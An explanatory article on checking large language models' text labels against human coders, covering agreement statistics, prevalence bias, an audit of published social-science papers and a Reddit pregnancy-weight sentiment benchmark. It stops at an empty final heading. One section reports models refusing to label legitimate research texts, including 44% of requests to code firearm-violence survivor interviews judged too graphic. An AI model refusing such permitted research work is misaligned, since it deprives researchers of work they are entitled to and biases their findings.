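# Validating large language models as text annotators against human coders in social-science and public-health research

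## How a model's text labels are checked against human coders

Text annotation is the work of reading texts one at a time and giving each a label from a fixed list. The labels might record whether a newspaper article is about taxes, or whether a tweet supports a policy, opposes it or takes no side. Social scientists and public-health researchers annotate texts in order to count them, for example to find what share of the posts in a collection oppose a vaccine, or whether that share rose after a news event. Since 2023, many researchers have used large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to do this labeling, a practice called LLM annotation. Before treating the labels as data, researchers need to check how good they are, usually by having people label a sample of the same texts and comparing the results.

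Suppose a health agency collects 100,000 posts about a new vaccine and wants to know how many oppose it. Human coders read a random 1,000 of the posts and find 100 that do. A language model labels the same 1,000 posts, finding 70 of those 100 and wrongly flagging 90 of the other 900. The model labels 880 of the 1,000 posts correctly, but it labels 16% as opposing the vaccine when the true share is 10%.

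### Coding before language models

Content analysis is the older method of labeling texts. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff defined its goal as "replicable and valid inferences from texts". In its classic form, trained coders read every text and apply a codebook, which contains the written definitions and rules for assigning labels. Good coders are slow and expensive, and an archive of news articles or party manifestos soon grows too large for a team to read.

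Researchers found several ways around this. Some hired crowd workers, members of the public who do small paid tasks online. Crowd workers cost less than experts, but their labels were noisier because they had less training and less reason to pay attention. Other researchers wrote dictionaries, which are lists of words that a computer counts. A dictionary gives the same answer every time, but a rule that flags any post containing "vaccine" and "refuse" will also flag a nurse's complaint about patients who refuse vaccines. Others used supervised classifiers, statistical programs that learn from hand-labelled texts which word patterns go with which label, then label the rest. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) recounts that researchers regarded all these automated methods as rough approximations of human reading. They judged a method by its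 agreement with hand-coded labels and blamed the algorithm for any disagreement.

### What a prompt-based annotator does

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) compares this to a very large logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a few variables. A language model uses thousands of variables, which it computes internally.

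The researcher writes a prompt that contains the codebook and one post and ends by asking for a single label. The model's most likely reply is then "opposed" or "not opposed". Software can restrict the reply to the permitted labels, so nobody has to extract the label from a longer answer. The researcher does not train the model on the task, though the prompt may include a few labelled examples.

A classifier has to be trained on human labels, but a prompted model can label all 100,000 posts before anyone has read one. Human labels are now needed to check the model's output, which looks equally tidy whether or not the labels are right. Fang and colleagues caution that the most likely continuation is not necessarily the correct label.

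### The check, step by step

The first step is to write a codebook. A label such as "opposes the vaccine" needs rules for ambiguous cases, such as a post that objects to a mandate but not to the vaccine itself, or a joke that mocks people who refuse it. Nakamura and colleagues borrow a distinction from political science between the background concept, which is everything people might mean by vaccine opposition, and the systematized concept, which is the one formulation a study adopts. The codebook defines the systematized concept, and the prompt should include the same rules so that people and the model work from the same instructions.

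Researchers next build a human reference set, or gold standard, of labelled texts against which to judge the model. Two or more coders label the same posts independently. The researchers measure how often the coders agree, then settle the disputed posts by discussion or by bringing in another coder, a step called adjudication. If trained coders reach only moderate agreement with each other, near-perfect agreement between them and a model is not a realistic target. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to set the level of agreement they need before they start, based on the analysis they plan.

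The model then labels the reference posts. Most researchers try several prompts and keep the best, which can easily make the model look more accurate than it is. If ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 88% and make independent errors on a test of 200 posts, the best of them will score about 91.5% on average, by luck alone. Fang and colleagues therefore split the labelled texts into three parts. Researchers use 10 to 20% to write and revise prompts freely, 40 to 60% to compare a fixed list of candidate prompts, and the last 20 to 30% only once, for the final score. None of the texts in this last, held-out set may appear as examples in the prompt. With these proportions, a team that wants 1,000 posts in its final test has to label between about 3,300 and 5,000 in all, which partly explains why researchers skip the step.

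Last come the comparison of the two sets of labels and, if the result is good enough, the labelling of the full collection.

### Counting the errors

Everything in the comparison starts from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each reference label received each model label. For the vaccine posts it looks like this:

| | Model: opposed | Model: not opposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
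| **Reference: opposed** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **Reference: not opposed** | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| **Total** | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of posts on which the two labels match, here (70 + 810) / 1,000 = 0.88. Researchers can compare it with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of giving every post the most common label. Labeling all 1,000 posts "not opposed" would give an accuracy of 0.90, higher than the model's, without identifying any opposed posts.

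Because one class is nine times the size of the other, the errors need to be examined separately for each class. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly opposed posts that the model finds (70 / 100 = 0.70). Specificity is the share of the other posts that the model correctly leaves unflagged (810 / 900 = 0.90). Precision is the share of flagged posts that really do oppose the vaccine (70 / 160 = 0.44). More than half of the flagged posts are false alarms because the model wrongly flags 10% of the 900 other posts, or 90 posts, and correctly flags only 70.

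The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity in a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of two numbers:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 0.54

That score is for the opposed class. The "not opposed" class has an F1 of 0.93, and papers often publish an average of the two. Macro F1 counts both classes equally and comes to 0.73, while weighted F1 weights each class by its size and comes to 0.89. All of these scores come from the same 1,000 posts, but a reader who sees only the weighted F1 would not know that the model performs poorly on the class the agency cares about.

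These measures are also estimated from different numbers of posts. Sensitivity here depends on the 100 opposed posts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.79. With a reference set of 200 posts, 20 of them opposed, the interval would run from 0.50 to 0.90.

Sensitivity and precision depend on whose labels are treated as the standard. If the model's labels became the standard instead of the human coders', the values of sensitivity and precision would swap, while accuracy and F1 would stay the same. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) point out that F1 is the same quantity medical statisticians call the proportion of positive agreement, and they use it for pairs of doctors when neither is the standard. This distinction matters when researchers doubt that human labels should be the standard, a dispute that arises in the relabelling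 of fourteen political-science studies.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders who ignore the texts will still agree some of the time, so raw agreement alone cannot show whether a coder is paying attention. In a teaching example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, one observer answers "yes" for 20 people out of 100. A second observer also answers "yes" for 20 and agrees with the first on 80 people. A third answers "no" for everyone and also agrees with the first on 80.

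Cohen's kappa was the psychologist Jacob Cohen's answer, in 1960:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two coders would reach if each used every label as often as they do now but assigned the labels without regard to the text. In the vaccine example, the human coders label 10% of posts "opposed" and the model labels 16% "opposed". If the two sets of labels were independent, both would be "opposed" on 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.016 of the posts and "not opposed" on 0.90 × 0.84 = 0.756, for a chance agreement of 0.772. Observed agreement is 0.88, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772) = 0.108 / 0.228 = 0.47. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The program that labels every post "not opposed" gets 0 because its accuracy and its chance agreement are both 0.90. In the York example, the attentive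 observer scores 0.37 and the naysayer 0.

Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. The model and the human coders disagree on 12% of posts, compared with the 22.8% expected by chance, so they disagree a little over half as often as they would by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement directly. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, presents it as a coefficient for any setting where two or more methods of generating data apply to the same items. Its general form is

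α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha calculates expected disagreement differently from Cohen's kappa, by pooling the labels from people and the model. In the example, "opposed" appears 260 times among the 2,000 labels (1,000 from people, 1,000 from the model). Two labels drawn at random from that pool without replacement differ with probability 0.226. The observed disagreement is 0.12, so alpha is 1 − 0.12 / 0.226 = 0.47, the same as kappa to two decimals.

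Kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own labeling habits, so part of a model's tendency to over-flag goes into the chance term. Alpha treats the coders as interchangeable, so in a large sample a coder's unusual habits lower it slightly more than they lower kappa. Alpha also works with any number of coders, can be calculated when labels are missing, and has versions for ordered scales that penalize near misses less than large errors. That makes it the more practical choice when five people have each read a different part of the reference set.

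### Why kappa moves with class balance

Keep the model exactly as it is, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, and change only how common opposition is among the posts:

| True share opposed | Accuracy | Majority-class baseline | Precision | Kappa | Share the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 11.2% |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 16% |
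| 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 40% |

Accuracy falls down the table while kappa more than triples, and the model never changed.

The York course gives the algebra for a simpler case: two coders who are each right with probability *q*, whatever the true class, and a class whose true share is *p*. Then

κ = p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) / (1 − 2q)²]

The term p(1 − p) is largest when the classes are evenly split and shrinks towards zero as one becomes rare, and kappa shrinks with it. Two coders who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of posts whatever the split, but their kappa is 0.64 if half the posts are opposed, 0.39 if 10% are, and 0.12 if 2% are.

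In real data too, raters can agree on most items and still get a low kappa or alpha when one label is much more common than the others. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.027 because nearly every answer was the same. Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern in four political text tasks where fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Human coders agreed on more than 85% of texts, but alpha stayed below 0.45. They add that with only 100 texts per task, changing a single label can shift alpha greatly.

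Kappa falls when one category is rare, even if the error rate stays the same. Many users regard this as a defect, but there is a fair defence. Vanbelle and colleagues define reliability as the ability of an assessment to distinguish between the cases in a particular population, and when almost all the cases are alike, the same error rate makes them harder to tell apart. The precision column shows a similar effect. At 2% opposition, seven in eight flagged posts are false alarms, and a coefficient that stayed high would obscure this. Researchers should not compare kappas across collections with different mixes of categories as if they measured the coders' skill.

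Fang and colleagues recommend balancing the reference set across the labels, since a random sample may hold too few examples of a rare class to test the model on it. But a sample with extra cases of a rare class produces higher kappa and precision than the full collection would. If the extra posts are typical of their class, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and researchers can use these two figures to recompute kappa and precision for the collection's actual mix of labels, or at least report the mix they used.

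Papers tend to translate kappa into a word, usually one from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Landis and Koch introduced their labels for an example in which two neurologists had diagnosed multiple sclerosis from the same records. They called 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", and described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary". *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* uses both these bands and a stricter set from McHugh. On McHugh's scale, the vaccine model's 0.47 drops from "moderate" to "weak", and a kappa of 0.70 drops from "substantial" to "moderate".

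The confidence interval around a kappa can also span more than one of Landis and Koch's bands. The model's kappa on 1,000 posts has a 95% interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.56, which covers parts of both "fair" and "moderate". For two obstetricians who each classified 20 fetal heart traces, Vanbelle and colleagues compute a kappa of 0.69 with an interval from 0.38 to 1.00, which extends from "fair" to "almost perfect".

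### Reliability, validity and stability

All the coefficients so far measure agreement, but coders can agree on the wrong thing. Reliability means that different coders following the same instructions give the same text the same label. Validity means that the label captures the concept the researcher set out to measure. If the codebook tells everyone to count objections to a mandate as opposition to the vaccine, two careful coders and a good model may agree almost perfectly, but the agency will still not learn how many people oppose the vaccine. Improving validity can also reduce reliability. Keyword counts are perfectly repeatable but often measure a concept poorly, and replacing them with holistic judgements may capture the concept better while leaving readers more room to differ.

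Fang and colleagues work through a small example in their guide. Students had described their study goals to a simple chatbot, and experts had scored how *specific* each goal was, from 0 to 2. The guide's Python code runs Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. On the first ten conversations, the model matched the experts three times and scored exactly one point too high seven times, giving an alpha of 0.222. In one of those seven cases, the model wrote that the goal was "specific, measurable, and actionable". The prompt had not told it to disregard measurability and actionability, which are different qualities from specificity. After several rounds of revision, alpha reached 0.894. Ten conversations are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they were enough to show the direction of the errors and suggest a cause, which alpha alone would not have done.

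Researchers call comparing a model's labels with a reference set a test of convergent validity, because two measures of the same thing should agree. It is the most common check in the published work that *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) covers. If the reference labels don't capture the concept, agreement with them shows only reliability.

Krippendorff, in *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, uses "stability" for a single coder's consistency over time. Human coders drift as they tire or change their minds. A language model's labels can vary because it draws its next token partly at random. Setting the "temperature", the parameter that governs this randomness, to zero suppresses most of that variation, though some may remain. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change labels, and a company can update a model behind the same web service without announcing it. Törnberg,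 in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024), lists prompt stability analysis among his proposed standards, separately from validation of the model.

It is right to assess stability separately from accuracy, because a stable annotator can be useless. For example, a program that labels every post "not opposed" is perfectly stable but never identifies opposition. Running a model five times and taking the majority label reduces random variation, but it does not help if the model misreads sarcasm the same way on every run. Researchers sometimes report agreement between repeated runs as evidence of quality, but it shows only that the labels are reproducible.

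### From labels to a share of opinion

The simplest way to get the percentage the agency wanted is to divide the number of posts the model flags by the total, which treats every label as correct. Statisticians call the result a plug-in estimate. On the 1,000 reference posts, it is 160 / 1,000, or 16%, while the true prevalence is 10%.

The two kinds of error work in opposite directions. The 30 missed posts pull the estimate down and the 90 false alarms push it up, and the difference, 60 posts, is the whole of the six-point error. If the model had missed 30 posts and raised 30 false alarms, the estimate would have been exactly right with 60 labels wrong. A plug-in estimate can therefore be good when the labels are mediocre and bad when accuracy is high. For any true share *p*, the expected figure is

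plug-in share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

which for this model works out at 0.10 + 0.60 × p. Even if nobody opposed the vaccine, the model would report 10%. At a true share of 25% the errors happen to cancel, and above that the model reports too little opposition instead of too much. Changes over time come out too small as well: if real opposition doubled from 10% to 20%, the reported share would go from 16% to 22%.

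Labeling more posts with the model does not correct the plug-in figure. Across all 100,000 posts, the ordinary 95% confidence interval around that figure would be narrow, from about 15.8% to 16.2%, but centered on the wrong number. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the labels. Researchers can correct the figure with a random sample of posts coded by humans, as they have done with political tweets in Germany.

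Comparisons between groups can also be misleading, because a model may read some people's writing better than others'. Suppose 10% of posts in each of two regions oppose the vaccine, and the model finds 70% of them in both. Its specificity is 0.90 in one region and 0.95 in the other, where people write more plainly. The plug-in estimates are then 16% and 11.5%, and the agency sees a regional difference in opinion that does not exist. Fang and colleagues advise researchers planning such comparisons to stratify the reference set by group so that they can measure the error rates in each.

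## What published social-science papers do: an audit of eight journals

Few papers in leading social-science journals carry out every step of such a check. Meera Desai, Dallas Card and Abigail Jacobs of the University of Michigan documented this in *Validating LLMs in social science*. They downloaded all 2,143 research articles published between 2022 and September 2025 in three political science journals, *Nature Human Behaviour*, and the psychology section of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They also searched three sociology journals online and found no qualifying articles.

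The auditors kept articles containing terms such as "GPT" or "Llama". Two coders then selected those in which researchers had prompted a language model to assign a number or category to a social concept, such as sentiment or ideology. They excluded papers that studied the model itself rather than people. That left 27 papers, all from 2023 or later, with 50 measurement tasks. In 47 of the tasks the model annotated or coded data, and in the other three it stood in for survey respondents.

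The audit covers all 27 papers that met its criteria, so its counts have no sampling error. But the papers come from a narrow set of journals in the first three years of the practice. PNAS supplied 28 of the 50 tasks, and one paper contributed ten. The auditors' own coding also falls short of what they recommend. One author and a graduate assistant each coded about half of the papers, and the author then reviewed the assistant's half. The auditors published no agreement statistic, so a difference of one or two tasks between categories means little.

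### What the 27 papers checked

The audit's text gives 39 tasks in which researchers compared the model's output with a reference, but its chart gives 38. The table uses the figures from the text.

| | Tasks | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| All measurement tasks | 50 | 27 |
| Compared with any reference | 39 | 22 |
| Compared with human labels or survey answers | 30 | 16 |
| Compared with another computational method | 16 | 12 |
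| Used a human reference but gave no intercoder reliability | 6 | 5 |
| Reported no validation | 8 | 6 |

The human and computational rows overlap because some tasks had both kinds of reference. Of the eight tasks without any reported validation, five produced measurements for a paper's main analysis. Researchers sometimes validated only some of their tasks. In a meta-analysis of who believes misinformation, a model labelled headlines for four concepts, and the researchers checked only the labels for the concept most central to their question.

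For eight tasks, the reference came from an off-the-shelf computational tool such as LIWC, which counts words from psychological dictionaries. For six of those tasks, researchers never checked the tool on their own kind of text. Without that check, the model and the tool may agree because they share a mistake, and when they disagree, researchers can't tell which one is wrong.

For the six tasks with no reported intercoder reliability, readers cannot tell whether a model that matches the human labels on 80% of texts agrees with them nearly as often as two trained coders would agree with each other, or far less often.

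Researchers most often reported percent agreement or a correlation. A model can achieve high percent agreement by guessing the most common class, as the vaccine example showed. Correlation doesn't detect a constant error, so a model that scores every text exactly one point too high still correlates perfectly with the human coders.

In one case, the human labels covered 50 of 68,000 posts. This is a weak check because 50 is a small sample, and it would be almost as weak for a collection of 5,000. If 10% of the posts belong to the class of interest, a random sample of 50 will contain about five of them. A model that finds four of the five has an estimated sensitivity of 0.80, with a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 0.96. If the class makes up 2% of posts, the sample will contain none more than a third of the time.

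### Two thin checks in public health

In *A comparative study on the credibility of ischemic stroke treatment information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 3,981 posts from the Chinese social media platforms Weibo and REDnote. They had Doubao, a Chinese language model, score each post for its language and for the medical evidence for the treatment it described. To check the scores, two of the authors rated 20 posts, five from each combination of platform and source (professional or lay), and settled their differences by discussion. They did not measure how often they agreed before the discussion.

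The model's scores matched the agreed human scores on only 9 of the 20 posts, despite a high rank correlation of 0.959. The average gap across all 20 posts was 1.05 points, so the 11 mismatched posts were off by almost two points on average. The scale for medical evidence runs only from −3 to +3.

A rank correlation measures whether the posts come out in a similar order, but the study's comparisons depend on the scores themselves. On Weibo, 88% of lay posts scored zero for evidence, against 76% of professional posts, and a one-point error can move a post into or out of the zero category. Five posts per group are also too few to show whether the model scores posts by professionals and patients equally well. Gu and colleagues call the agreement preliminary and do not argue that the model can replace manual rating.

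*Evaluation of the Finnish Exposure Notification App "Koronavilkku"* (Kitowska, Pihlajamäki and colleagues, 2026), a study of Finland's COVID-19 app, shows how much reporting which labels were confused can add to an agreement coefficient. The study used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, to classify 813 open-ended survey answers as positive, neutral, negative or "not understandable". One reviewer labelled a random 100 of them and agreed with the model on 63%, for a kappa of 0.486. Because only one person labelled the sample, it is unclear how many of the model's labels in the remaining 37% a second person would also have disputed.

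The model classified positive and negative answers well, but it put many neutral ones in the "not understandable" class. These were mostly suggestions for new features or remarks that the respondent had nothing to say. The study's published shares are 39% negative, 30% neutral, 19% positive and 12% not understandable, so the neutral share is probably too low.

The main comparison looks safer. The model labelled 24% of app users' answers positive, against 7% of nonusers' answers. It labelled about the same share of each group's answers "not understandable" (12% and 13%), so confusion over that label cannot explain the gap.

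### The advice in the methods literature

Much of the published advice on annotating with language models disregards validation. For *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) screened 1,592 papers and kept 93 that either benchmark language models on social-science annotation or advise on their use. Of these, 85 recommend using the models, at least under some conditions, and eight advise against it. Baumann and colleagues count 48 of the 85 as disregarding validation.

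Of the 93 papers, 77 tested models on real datasets, so at least 32 of the 48 must have compared a model with existing labels. The figure more likely means that these papers recommend the method without telling readers to validate it on their own texts. If so, the omission matters because good results on one task do not carry over to the next. The auditors found researchers justifying their choice of model by its reputation or by earlier work showing that it codes text reliably. Only four of the 93 papers mention the risk that labeling errors will produce false findings in later analyses. Baumann and colleagues went on to measure that risk by retesting 2,361 hypotheses.

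Papers often publish too little detail for anyone else to repeat the validation. The 27 audited papers give the prompt for 45 of the 50 tasks and name the model for 48, though the name is often just "ChatGPT", which has covered many different models. The papers explain how the model's reply was turned into a number or category for only six tasks.

### Texts the model will not label

A model sometimes declines to answer, or a company's content filter blocks a text. Researchers reported how they handled unusable replies for 21 of the 50 audited tasks. One team discarded the posts that set off the filter, and another kept asking until the model produced a number.

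Discarding refused texts is harmless only if they resemble the rest. Suppose again that 10,000 of the health agency's 100,000 posts oppose the vaccine. A model correctly labels every post it accepts, but it refuses 30% of the opposed posts, because abusive posts are concentrated there, and 2% of the others. It then labels 95,200 posts, 7,000 of them as opposed, and the agency reports 7.4% opposition instead of 10%. If the agency also leaves the refused posts out of its validation sample, the model's measured accuracy will be 100%.

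Refusal rates can be far higher than that. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) describes using models to code interviews with survivors of firearm violence. On average the models refused 44% of each request, most often on the grounds that the survivors' accounts were too graphic. The researchers had asked the models to come up with themes, which is a looser task than choosing from a fixed list of labels, but both tasks carry the risk that the passages most relevant to the study are the most likely to be lost.

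In one audited paper, the model seemed to refuse texts that contained no clear signal, and in another, removing the refused texts left the overall results unchanged. The auditors doubt that either finding generalizes. The safe course is to report the number of refusals, broken down by any groups the study compares, and have people label a random sample of the refused texts.

### Concepts that nobody defined

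For 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. One prompt read "Is the following post offensive?" and required a 1 or a 0 in reply. Seven tasks had a dictionary-style definition in the prompt. Only four had a detailed definition with rules for what to include and exclude, such as a rule that praise for one's own party counts as party solidarity but attacks on opponents do not.

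Halterman and Keith (2026) argue in *What is a protest anyway?* that neither a better model nor a statistical correction can repair a badly defined concept. They distinguish scoring errors, where the coder mislabels a case the codebook settles, from conceptualization errors, where the codebook leaves the case open. In the second kind, even a coder who follows the codebook perfectly can give a label the researcher did not intend. Human coders tend to expose these gaps in training, when they ask whether a strike counts as a protest or how many people it takes to make one, whereas a model returns a plausible label without asking.

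Codebooks disagree about what counts as a protest. ACLED, a project that records political violence and protest around the world, requires at least three participants and excludes events where the participants are violent. The Automatic Content Extraction program, an older language-technology project, expressly includes riots, so a report of young people smashing shop windows is a protest only under its definition. Neither definition is wrong, but a researcher who thinks peaceful protests lose governments votes needs ACLED's.

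Halterman and Keith's simulation settings make it possible to work this through. They imply that 14.4% of documents describe a peaceful protest and another 5% a violent event. Suppose the researcher writes a codebook that does not mention violence, so coders count both. The researcher also corrects the model's share by prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample, the researcher calculates how far the model's share exceeds theirs on that sample, and then subtracts the difference from the model's share for the whole collection. The expected results are:

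| | Codebook excludes violent events | Codebook omits the question |
|---|---|---|
| Model mislabels 10% of documents, no correction | 21.6% | 25.6% |
| Same model, corrected with human labels | 14.4% | 19.4% |
| Model that never errs | 14.4% | 19.4% |

The correction and the perfect model work as intended in both columns, but in the second column their results are five points too high because the human coders made the same mistake as the model.

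Halterman and Keith ran the equivalent test on a regression, estimating the effect of protests on an outcome from 10,000 simulated documents, 1,000 of them with human labels. With the complete codebook, the corrected estimates centered on the true effect and became more precise as the simulated model's error rate fell from 20% to zero. With the incomplete codebook, they missed the true effect at every error rate. The simulation used no real texts and no language model, and its result follows almost directly from its design. It shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it distorts published findings. The argument also depends on every text having one correct label under a given codebook, so it doesn't apply to many judgements of tone or offensiveness.

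Evidence is mixed on whether putting the full definition in the prompt helps. The auditors cite a finding from *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) that detailed definitions sometimes lower a model's performance, but the finding is narrower than it sounds. Halterman and Keith gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, a codebook with 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan and removed parts of it step by step. The model did better with only the category names than with the names and definitions together. It did best with the whole codebook, including clarifications and examples, though its weighted F1 was only 0.53.

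Halterman and Keith's other tests suggest why a definition might not help. When they shuffled the category names, so that the definition of a riot might appear under another category's name, Mistral-7B and a similar-sized Llama model became less accurate because they were relying partly on the familiar meaning of the names. Both models also did poorly when the researchers added a rule that a category did not apply if the text discussed an elephant, then inserted a sentence about elephants into some texts. These 2024 results come from models far weaker than today's, so they don't show how well a current model follows a codebook. But a researcher can run the same tests on any model in an afternoon to check whether it is applying the study's definitions or relying on the familiar meaning of the category names.

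An estimate can still be right when the prompt leaves out the definition, as long as the people who label the random sample have the complete codebook. For example, one model reported 25.6% protests because its prompt did not mention violence. If human coders with the complete codebook find protests in 14.4% of the sample, the correction subtracts the 11-point difference and the estimate is right. A worse prompt makes the corrected estimate less precise, because larger errors in the model's labels add noise. But if the human coders have an incomplete codebook, no later step can detect the resulting error. The auditors take a similar view: a precise definition does not always have to go into the prompt, because its main purpose is to give researchers something to validate the labels against.

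## Reddit posts on pregnancy weight: building the human reference set

The labels a model has to match depend on who the coders are, which texts they read and what happens when they disagree. Rashid, White and colleagues (2026) reported these choices in unusual detail in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*. They wanted to know whether models could tell positive, neutral and negative Reddit posts about gaining weight in pregnancy apart.

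### From 714 posts to 200 reference labels

The team searched seven forums for 144 phrases such as "pregnancy pounds" and found 714 posts. Three members removed the irrelevant ones, leaving 600 posts and 15,019 comments on them from other users. They settled disagreements about relevance by discussion and did not record how many there were. Of the 600 posts, 558 came from r/babybumps.

The researchers then drew a random sample of 210 posts, stratified by forum and period. Two of them, one a specialist in pregnancy weight gain, independently labelled the overall emotional tone of each post. They agreed on 124 of the 210 posts (59.0%), for a kappa of 0.344. These figures imply a chance agreement of (0.590 − 0.344) / (1 − 0.344) = 0.375, or about 79 posts.

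A third researcher independently labelled the 86 disputed posts, and any label with two votes became the reference label. That settled 76 posts. The team left the other 10 out of the benchmark because each researcher had chosen a different label. Of the remaining 200 posts, 104 were neutral, 49 positive and 47 negative.

Rashid and colleagues used 40 of these posts to choose prompts, took examples for the prompts from another 10, and kept 150 for the final test. Forty posts are not many for choosing a prompt. Gemini-3-Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, had a weighted F1 of 0.666 with no examples in the prompt and 0.608 with five, and that gap amounts to only two or three posts.

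### What the models scored

Gemini-3-Flash did best of the ten models on the 150 test posts, with a weighted F1 of 0.662 and a kappa of 0.478. It matched the reference label on 98 posts (65%), compared with about 52% for answering "neutral" every time. The 95% interval around Gemini's F1 runs from 0.587 to 0.729 and contains the scores of all nine other models, so the test is too small to rank the models.

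In a separate analysis, the team fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller type of model that classifies text but does not write it, by training it further on 160 of the 200 labelled posts. They tested it on the other 40 and repeated the process until every post had served as a test post once. Its average F1 was 0.708, against 0.605 on the 150 test posts for the version without fine-tuning. Because the test posts differ, this does not show that the fine-tuned RoBERTa beats Gemini. BERTweet, a similar model, did not improve with the same training.

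The two experts scored 76.5% and 82.5% against the reference labels, compared with 65% for Gemini. The experts had an advantage because their own votes produced those labels, so both automatically matched the reference on every post where they agreed. They agreed with each other on only 62% of the 200 posts. A fair comparison would score the model and an expert against labels that neither had helped to make.

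### Disputed posts and the model's errors

Of Gemini's 52 errors, 29 (56%) were on posts the two experts had disagreed on. Those posts made up 63 of the 150 in the test set (42%). Rashid and colleagues later had the same experts label another 106 posts, and the same pattern appeared for both Gemini and GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that the team ran on its own computers.

| | Wrong where the experts agreed | Wrong where the experts disagreed |
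|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, 150 test posts | 23 of 87 (26%) | 29 of 63 (46%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash, 106 further posts | 15 of 68 (22%) | 19 of 38 (50%) |
| GPT-OSS, 106 further posts | 13 of 68 (19%) | 18 of 38 (47%) |

Nakamura and colleagues found something similar in three other validation studies. Many recent models matched a human coder less often on texts where the other two coders disagreed, and the 13 models they tested also disagreed more with one another on those texts.

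Some of the labels counted as errors in the right-hand column may be correct. The reference label on each disputed post was decided by two votes to one, and a different third coder might have reversed it. The relabelling of fourteen political-science studies bears on whether human disagreement should count as error at all. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the errors, though, since Gemini also got about a quarter of the undisputed posts wrong.

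The score also depends on what researchers do with disputed texts. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether AI systems with long-term memory know when to apply a user's stored preferences, keeps only the cases on which all three annotators agreed. If Rashid and colleagues had kept only the posts on which their first two experts agreed, Gemini's accuracy would have been 74% instead of 65%. Keeping only clear cases is reasonable in a benchmark, where the point is to interpret each mistake, but the resulting score misleads a researcher who is about to label a whole collection that includes ambiguous posts.

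Dropping 10 of 210 posts does much less damage. The experts' agreement rises from 59% to 62%. In the reference set, 47 of 200 posts (23.5%) are negative, but each of the 10 dropped posts had one vote for "negative". The share would be 22.4% if none of them were counted as negative and 27.1% if all were. Researchers can publish this range without extra work.

### Written rules and the choice of labels

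Rashid and colleagues describe some of the posts on which the experts disagreed. In one, the writer celebrated a reassuring glucose test but was distressed about her weight. One expert labeled the post positive and the other negative. In another, the writer had gained a lot of weight, said her clinician was not worried, and asked whether this was typical. The experts disagreed over whether that post was neutral or negative.

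The experts were told to judge the overall tone of each post. The study's records show no validated codebook and no practice round for coders to compare their readings. A written rule on whether a worried question counts as negative would settle how to label the second post. The first post needs a label that the scheme lacks, so a rule would help little.

Xia, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping online patient reviews onto a data-informed service-experience framework*, classified 2,381 online reviews of hospitals in Wuxi, China, as positive, negative or mixed. They wrote their coding manual after trial coding several hundred reviews and discussing them with senior clinicians, and they fixed its rules for borderline cases before formal coding began. Two coders then agreed on the tone of 89% of reviews (kappa 0.80) and on which of five aspects of care a review mainly concerned for 91% (kappa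 0.84). In the full collection, 47% of reviews were classified as mixed, so a scheme without that label would have forced a choice between positive and negative for nearly half of them.

Better rules probably explain only part of the gap between 0.80 and 0.344. People write hospital reviews to praise or complain, which makes their tone easier to read, and Xia and colleagues excluded reviews with no clear direction from the tone analysis.

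Unwritten standards can also change over time. In the first round, 23.5% of the reference labels on Reddit posts were negative. In the later batch of 106 posts, labeled by the same experts with the same instruction, 58 (55%) were negative. That difference is far too large to be chance if both batches were random draws from the same collection. Either the later posts were more negative, or the experts had shifted their line between neutral and negative. Mixing some posts from the first batch into the second round would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

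Gemini labelled 77.5% of the 400 posts outside the reference sample as negative, more than three times the experts' share in the first round. On the 106 posts that both labelled, Gemini marked 85 as negative and the experts marked 58. Rashid and colleagues state that the 77.5% is not an estimate of how common negative posts are.

### Who codes, and how many

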